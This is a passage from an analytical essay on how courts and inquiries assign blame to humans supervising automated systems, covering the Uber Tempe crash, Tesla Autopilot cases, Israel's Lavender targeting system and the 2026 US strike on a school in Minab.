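American courts have dealt more with people who supervise automated cars than with people who supervise weapons. The jobs are similar, since in both a person watches a machine work and takes over if something goes wrong. In several of the car cases, the person did not watch the road and somebody died, and prosecutors, judges and one jury had to decide who was to blame. The records of these cases are also far more complete than those most armed forces would publish.

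### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's only operator, was in the driver's seat. She was on the loop, since Uber required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

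The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), using data from the car and video from a camera that faced the driver's seat.

| Seconds before impact | The car's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
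| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to "bicycle" but predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

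Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. Uber's trainers prepared operators for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. The company therefore knew about this hazard and relied on its operators to handle it.

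Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the danger time to pass or the operator time to act, but the system did not tell the operator that the delay had begun. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to reduce the impact.

Volvo's emergency braking, standard on the car, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought their radars would interfere with each other and the brakes could not handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

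Vasquez's personal phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, starting a few minutes before the car reached a public road. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such activity. According to a 2022 Wired article, her lawyers maintained that she was only listening to the show and had been reading work messages on her company phone.

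*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The NTSB's analysis largely answers this objection, since it estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash. This is a short time, but Vasquez had much more opportunity to prevent a death than an operator who gets two seconds and no video.

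### How Uber had arranged the job

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the recording and gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, put two people in each car.

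The NTSB considered the second operator a layer of safety, both as another observer and as a reminder to the driver to stay attentive. A colleague in the passenger seat would probably have noticed that a television show was playing, although a second person does not always catch what the first one misses.

Uber could also have noticed Vasquez's inattention. Cameras facing the drivers recorded every trip, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

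The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

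The NTSB had put the organisation's failings first in the McCain case, perhaps because that ship's sailors were trying to steer, whereas Vasquez was not watching the road. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That description fits well with attention that drifts after 73 trips round the same route, but it is less convincing for a show that was already playing when the car left for the road. Uber's disciplinary records nevertheless gave the company reason to expect both kinds of distraction.

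### The prosecution of Vasquez

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber but did not explain the conclusion in detail. The company had already settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

The Uber car's backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

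Arizona defines endangerment as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It was the lesser charge, even though recklessness is a more culpable state of mind than the gross negligence required for negligent homicide. Unlike homicide, endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. At a homicide trial, Vasquez's lawyers could have argued that Herzberg died because Uber's system held off braking and Volvo's was switched off. Because of the plea, no court had to consider that argument.

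### Kevin Aziz Riad

Uber paid and trained Vasquez to supervise a car, whereas Tesla's customers do the same job unpaid and with hardly any training. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over.

On 29 December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. This appears to have been the first US felony prosecution of a driver using a widely available driver-assistance system.

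Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, which has the effect of a conviction without an admission of guilt. In June 2023 a judge gave him two years' probation, and he later had to pay $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. As in Vasquez's case, the plea meant no jury decided how much attention the driver was legally required to give or how far the system had encouraged him to relax.

### Benavides v. Tesla

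A civil jury in Miami did consider the manufacturer's part in a crash. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people on foot. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla.

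Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot would normally have kept to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but gave no audible warning and did not brake. The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

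Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and similar roads, and only with a fully attentive driver. But the car let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane country road where McGee crashed.

Tesla also had data showing that McGee was a poor supervisor. In three months, Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system.

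Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and it had good evidence. McGee admitted that he knew it was his job to watch the road and stop at signs. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

Bloom let the case go to trial anyway. She reasoned that an injury can have more than one legal cause, so McGee's admission did not make him the only cause. The plaintiffs' experts had given evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have paid more attention if Tesla had limited where the system worked and monitored drivers better.

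Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn McGee, because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the question was instead whether people would find it obvious that they could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. A person can overestimate a machine in this way while accepting full responsibility for it.

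Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. This makes it more like a weapon case, because Benavides Leon, like the people in the drone's target car, had never agreed to trust the machine.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The Express Tribune (2025), carrying a Reuters story, reported that the jurors put the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share of that was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. McGee was not a defendant because he had settled separately with the plaintiffs.

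Such percentages are a jury's judgment of relative fault. Unlike Douer and Meyer's responsibility score, they do not measure causal influence, and another jury could easily have chosen 50% or 15%. More importantly, the jury held the manufacturer liable even though it found the driver mostly at fault.

The punitive damages suggest that the jury took a harsher view of Tesla than its 33% share of fault indicates. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the judge told jurors that gross negligence meant conduct so reckless or careless that it amounted to conscious disregard or indifference to people's lives, safety or rights, which is close to recklessness. Tesla had more time than McGee to think about the danger. In 2017 the NTSB had urged six carmakers, including Tesla, to restrict driver-assistance systems to suitable roads and to get better at detecting inattentive drivers.

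### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law group, supports Tesla and argues that punitive damages are not justified when a manufacturer followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less at fault than the driver. It cites a Florida appeals court's 2025 decision to reject punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*.

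The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also backed Tesla, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported. They want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. They argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

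The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness. The court has not yet ruled. The punitive award seems more vulnerable than the rest of the judgment. *Banner* and Florida's statutory cap both count against it, while the rule that an injury can have several causes is well established.

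### The moral crumple zone

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that automated systems can do the reverse, because blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Elish draws her evidence mainly from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

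In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that in both cases people focused on the operators' errors, even though designers and managers had shaped what the operators could see and do.

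Two accidents can illustrate this pattern but cannot show how common it is. The official inquiries were also fairer to the operators than much of the public discussion. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, for example, criticised the plant's training, its control room and the regulator as well as its operators.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea, which concerned people with little control over the system. Vasquez could see the road and brake, so she had enough control to intervene. Uber had also told her not to use her phone. Her duty was clear and she broke it. It would be misleading to say she was blamed for a failure she could do nothing about.

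Still, Uber had given one person a job that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague beside her, and rarely checked whether operators were watching. Only Vasquez was criminally convicted. She could be guilty and still have taken blame that belonged to others. This form of Elish's idea is probably the most useful for the law, because it does not require showing that the operator was innocent.

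In McGee's case, by contrast, the jury rejected Tesla's attempt to place all of the blame on him. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", which comes very close to describing a moral crumple zone, although there is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial.

The difference has a lot to do with the kind of proceeding. A criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty, and prosecutors had charged only the drivers. A civil jury can divide fault by percentage and assign a share to someone who is not a party to the case.

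### What carries over to weapons

The way these cases treated foreseeable inattention could apply almost unchanged to a weapon. Uber knew that its operators used phones, and Tesla knew that McGee kept ignoring warnings. An armed force that knows from its logs that an operator approves every target within a second has the same kind of knowledge. If it leaves that operator in place, it cannot plausibly say later that nobody could have expected the operator to miss an error.

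Bloom's reasoning about warnings also applies to weapons. Operators who are told only to verify every target have not been warned that the software confuses loaded civilian cars with military trucks. A manufacturer or ministry that relied on a manual with only that instruction would repeat Tesla's mistake of pointing to a general instruction when the question was whether users had been warned of the specific danger.

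Dividing fault would also suit many of the military cases. A tribunal that could assign shares of the blame would not have had to choose between blaming Captain Wang for the Black Hawk shootdown and blaming nobody. But several features of military law make a case like *Benavides* very unlikely to succeed against a weapon's maker.

One difference is combatant immunity. The law of war generally prevents an enemy state from prosecuting soldiers for killings that comply with that law. Prosecutors in the victims' country therefore usually cannot charge a drone operator with negligent homicide, the kind of ordinary local charge that Vasquez and Aziz Riad faced. This immunity does not cover war crimes or stop the operator's own armed force from bringing charges such as dereliction of duty.

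In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. A contractor that hid test results about inattentive operators could lose this defence. Even then, a claim arising from combat could fail for the same reason the families' claims did in the Vincennes case.

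Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* needed an independent researcher to recover crash data that Tesla had told them did not exist, and Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Governments usually hold a weapon's logs and often classify them. The American government can ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, which can end a case before anyone examines the weapon's design.

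Most victims of American weapons also live abroad. Benavides Leon's family could sue in a court in their own state. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the United States but excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country, so the relatives of someone killed by a drone overseas normally could not use it, even where the bar on combat claims did not apply. The military may choose to pay them, but they have no equivalent right to put the operator's inattention and the weapon's design before a jury.

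## Israel's Lavender system in Gaza and the dispute over how targets were reviewed

In the *Benavides* trial, jurors could see how often McGee had ignored his car's warnings. There is much less evidence about Lavender, a decision-support system that Israeli intelligence officers used in Gaza. Public information comes mostly from anonymous officers and from official statements that contradict them about how thoroughly people checked the names Lavender produced. If officers barely checked the names, responsibility depends on whether they were neglecting their orders or following them.

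### The officers' account

The claims first appeared in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI that generated targets.

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It had learned the characteristics of known members and searched the rest of the population for people who shared them. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names, most of them supposed junior members.

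In earlier wars, officers built a case against each person, which was practical because they were pursuing a few dozen senior figures. After 7 October the army decided it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever their rank. That produced far more potential targets than officers could investigate one by one.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from the person's voice. The army believed the armed groups had no women in their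 military wings, so it treated any woman on the list as a mistake.

This check could not catch the errors the officers described as common, because men flagged by mistake would still have passed it. Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who happened to share a militant's name and nickname. B. said most of its mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger.

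Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior member. B. said the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a person on the list entered their family home, and the air force often bombed them there.

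The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the army did not approve automatic use of the list until about two weeks into the war. If both are right, the weakest form of review may have applied to relatively few strikes. But another officer said the high limits on civilian deaths were in force for most of the time he served.

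### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected most of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

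A longer account by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes several stages of review. An analyst identifies a target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. Officers from other professions add their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The procedures forbid analysts to rely on Lavender alone and require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for every strike.

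Nearly all of the IDF's account describes formal oversight. An army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name, so both accounts could be partly true. Figures for how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected would be better evidence of actual oversight, but the IDF's account includes none.

The evidence favours the officers' claim that Lavender makes predictions. +972 Magazine obtained video of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of a military AI centre. He described a tool that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and officers then set the threshold for an attack. His description closely matches the officers' account of Lavender, although he also stressed that people make the final decisions.

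### What The Washington Post found

In December 2024 The Washington Post published an investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Many spoke anonymously because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. Three people confirmed that Lavender scored how likely each person was to be a militant.

The Post found that vetting a recommended target could take from three minutes to five hours. Analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

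The later stages of review also had weaknesses. A former senior official said that the reports commanders received did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human analyst's. Commanders who do not know that a name came from a machine have no particular reason to ask about the machine's error rate.

One unit also used a very rough method to estimate how many civilians were in about 50 buildings. It compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower with the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier objected that the method ignored children without phones and phones that were switched off.

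Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets. They conclude that early reports that decisions were made within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted.

The first conclusion goes further than the Post's evidence. Review times of three minutes to five hours contradict the idea that every officer approved every name in seconds, but they don't refute the claim that some did. One of the Post's own sources also described the same check, which confirmed only that the target was male. Most likely, review varied between units and over time, and some of it was nominal.

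The 20-second figure is still weak evidence of general practice, because it comes from B. alone. A later article in +972 Magazine attributes it to "intelligence officers" in the plural, which makes it sound better supported than it was. The Guardian reported on the same testimony, but +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The Post did its own interviews, but because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot rule out that some of them also spoke to +972.

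| Claim | Evidence for it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts use Lavender | Official statements | Agrees, but calls it a database |
| Lavender scores how likely people are to be militants | Anonymous sources in both investigations, and a lecture describing a similar tool | Denies using AI for such predictions |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | Denies that such a kill list existed |
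| About 10% of its names were wrong | Anonymous officers' account of an internal check | Gives no error rate |
| Review took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer | Requires an independent examination |
| Officers sometimes checked only that the target was male | Anonymous sources in both investigations | Requires an independent examination |
| The army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths per junior target | Two anonymous officers, and soldiers' testimony to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which put the figure at about 15 | Assesses each strike individually |

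Outside assessments have been critical, but secrecy has limited them. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, finds that the military seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems.

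According to the Post, South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about what to bomb. The case is against the state, so it would not settle whether a particular officer was at fault.

### Bias or policy

Kahn and colleagues' second conclusion, that commanders had accepted a certain level of confidence, matters more for responsibility than the exact number of seconds.

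Suppose an officer has an hour for each name, access to the raw intelligence and an order to examine it independently. According to the file, the target gave away his phone last month, but the officer approves the strike because Lavender gave the phone's user a high score. This is automation bias, and an inquiry would reasonably start with the officer.

If the army has instead accepted a known error rate, told the officer that a high score is enough to approve any man as a target, and allowed 20 seconds to review each name, the officer is trusting the machine as much as the army asked. The main responsibility for the results of that policy then moves to the people who set it.

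The officers who spoke to +972 mostly described a policy in which the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's answer as an order. One said that mistakes were "treated statistically". B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when targets ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores. Experts interviewed for a later +972 article similarly attributed the deaths to human decisions rather than to a machine acting by itself.

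War on the Rocks (2026) makes this argument more generally. It attributes failures of judgment to doctrine, command climate and how armed forces evaluate their staff, and warns that misdiagnosing the problem leads institutions to fix the wrong thing. Training officers to be sceptical of Lavender, for example, would achieve little if their orders left them no time to act on their doubts.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that some critics have called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine" serving a state policy of mass killing, a charge the IDF rejects outright. If the critics were right, the length of each target review would matter much less, because the question would be about intent rather than carelessness.

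Automation bias may have influenced the review policy itself. B. said officers made fuller checks at first and stopped after finding that Lavender was right most of the time. But if the army had measured a 10% error rate, the people who relaxed the checks could not claim they thought the system was infallible.

People below the most senior level may also set policy. One officer told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered it a serious decision and said such decisions "were not made at high levels". Investigators would therefore have to find out who changed each threshold before considering whether a senior commander was criminally liable.

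The policy also does not automatically excuse the officers who carried it out. If 10% of names are wrong and an officer approves 50 in a day, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200. The officer can therefore be almost certain that they approved at least one wrong name that day, without knowing which. Whether that is reckless depends on whether the risk was justified, which depends largely on how much more checking the army could practicably have done.

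### What a review has to catch

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses "detection rate" to mean the share of a machine's false targets that a reviewer notices. If a list of 1,000 names has a 10% error rate, 100 names are wrong, and the detection rate determines how many of them reviewers catch. The table assumes that reviewers never reject a correct name.

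| Wrong names that review catches | Wrong names left | Error rate of the approved list |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |

If reviewers catch only 5% of the wrongly listed people, human approval barely changes the list. If strikes on the 95 who remain wrongly listed each also killed the 15 other people that the army reportedly allowed, 1,520 people would die without the military gain that was supposed to justify the deaths. This figure is an upper limit for a hypothetical list and does not estimate deaths in Gaza.

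A check that only confirms the target is male can catch only the wrong names that belong to women. If five of 100 wrong names were women's, even a perfect reviewer would catch only those five, whether they listened to each voice for 20 seconds or ten minutes. The public argument about review time can be misleading, because more time helps only if the reviewer has information that could reveal an error.

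The 10% figure is also uncertain. If the army's sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 13% because of sampling error alone. Lowering the score threshold would probably raise the error rate, since the list would then include people who less closely resembled known militants. The army also used the sample to check whether the people named were affiliated with Hamas, not whether they were the ones using the tracked phones or were at home when the bombs fell.

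The army could perhaps have checked each name more thoroughly. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or about eight eight-hour shifts per soldier. It would have taken longer because these soldiers had other work, including reviewing buildings. Even so, the army would have a hard time arguing that its only options were a 20-second review or none.

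### The duty to verify

Wolf uses the reports about Lavender, without assuming they are accurate, as an example to work out what the duty to take feasible precautions requires. Israel has not joined the treaty that sets out this duty, but Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is probably also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

Wolf reads the duty as covering the final human check and also an armed force's choices of method for finding targets, of characteristics for the software to look for, and of the score that makes someone a target. A precaution is feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. The higher a system's error rate, the harder it is to justify omitting a check that would reduce it. Halving a 20% error rate spares 100 people in every 1,000 named, whereas halving a 1% rate spares five.

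Wolf considers measuring the error rate a precaution, so the army's reported sample counts in its favour. But once the army found that one name in ten was wrong, it had to consider what else it could feasibly do.

Setting the threshold involves a similar trade-off. In one of Wolf's examples, software that flags only people with every suspicious characteristic is right 99% of the time but misses half of the real targets. A lower threshold finds more militants but also puts more civilians on the list. An officer who sees one name at a time cannot weigh these effects, so a commander has to do it.

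Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that lawyers and regulators have paid too little attention to decision-support systems because people assume they merely assist human decisions. Citing the reports about Israel, they contend that these systems increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets, and so can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. They are particularly concerned that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort oversight, and they want regulators to consider these systems as well as autonomous weapons.

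Some facts in the case study are disputed, but the argument does not depend on all of them. The IDF's own safeguards rely on an analyst independently examining each target. If there are too many names for that, the analyst is only nominally in the loop. A supervisor on the loop with clear video and five minutes to press a stop button could exercise more control than an officer whose approval is legally required but takes 20 seconds.

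Supporters of these tools believe they can help armed forces comply with the law. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, summarises their argument that software can process more information, reduce human error and limit harm to civilians. It then points out that this argument is hard to reconcile with the reports from Gaza. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

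B. made a more personal version of this argument, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgment of who is an enemy, and Wolf sees no inherent reason why AI should produce more false targets than people do. Testing the claim would require the error rate of human analysts under the same pressure, which the IDF's account does not provide.

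Greater accuracy may also fail to reduce the number of mistakes if an army uses the time it saves to attack more targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while Habsora, a related system that recommends buildings and other sites, produced 100 a day. That is 730 times as many. If Habsora's error rate were a tenth of the analysts', it would still produce 73 times as many wrong targets.

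The law of war applies to each attack separately and sets no limit on the number of lawful targets, so making more mistakes in total is not in itself a breach. But commanders who sharply increase the number of targets can foresee that each will get less scrutiny unless they also add reviewers. American commanders faced a similar problem in 2026, when they used Maven to help strike thousands of targets in Iran in a short time.

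## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The missiles struck on a school day and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and American targeting data still listed it as military. The IRGC is a branch of Iran's armed forces.

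A mistake about the school should have been easier to catch than a mistake about a person on Lavender's list. The school had stood in the same place for about a decade and was visible to satellites, while the people on the list moved around and lent their phones to relatives.

### What is known about the strike

The evidence that American missiles hit the school is strong. Weapons experts know of no other country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, as Shalev reported in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

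Early counts of the dead were mostly higher than later ones. Sara Hossain, who chairs the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, told the Human Rights Council in March that the strike had killed more than 168 people, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 61* (2026). Iranian authorities told The New York Times that it had killed at least 175, a figure that Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) repeats.

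In early April, Minab's prosecutor put the final toll at 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Shalev cites independent investigators who counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The three additional children may be pupils whose remains were never found.

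Accounts also differ on how many missiles hit the school. The UN mission counted two, a short time apart, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The first hit the lower floor and the second the upper floor, where children had moved. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis based on the military's preliminary findings, reports three. Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, concluded that American forces could have reconsidered the target after the first media reports and before striking again.

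The timing could greatly affect blame. A commander who released another missile after learning that the first had hit a school would be far more to blame than one who had never been told. But if planners had programmed all the missiles in advance, nobody may have had a chance to reconsider. Just Security lists this among the facts the Pentagon's investigators need to establish.

The school could be identified from public information. Satellite images that anyone could buy showed that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. They also showed pink and blue walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The school had had an online presence for years.

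### How the school became a target

Most of what the public knows about the targeting process comes from anonymous officials. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, draws on people directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and on more than two dozen others. The officials said they were limited in what they could share. They described small failures that added up, which is plausible but also avoids blaming any one person.

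The error began with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had labelled the site an IRGC facility. The label was presumably correct when an analyst entered it, but nobody changed it after the building became a school.

At least one person noticed that the site had changed. In 2019 an intelligence analyst logged remarks about the modifications in a system that was not connected to the main database that informs targeting. The analyst had looked and noticed, which people in the experiments often failed to do, but the remarks never reached the people choosing targets.

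In late February 2026 the Trump administration wanted a first strike large enough to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. The Minab site went into Maven, Palantir's targeting software, under its old label with other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day.

Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People involved in the inquiry said that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At that pace, even a low rate of outdated data leads to several wrong strikes. If one target in 200 had an outdated label, a list of 1,000 would contain five such targets.

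In earlier operations, teams specializing in reducing civilian harm might have reviewed the site. Their work includes mapping where civilians are and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack. These reviews were not compulsory, but they had become routine after the Biden administration expanded the teams in response to the 2021 Kabul drone strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the teams, cutting their staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

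No member of that team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning, either of which could have been enough to prevent a review. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to review 1,000 targets, while ten people would need about two days. It is unclear whether a review would have saved the school, but a specialist looking for civilians near the base would have had a good chance of noticing a playground.

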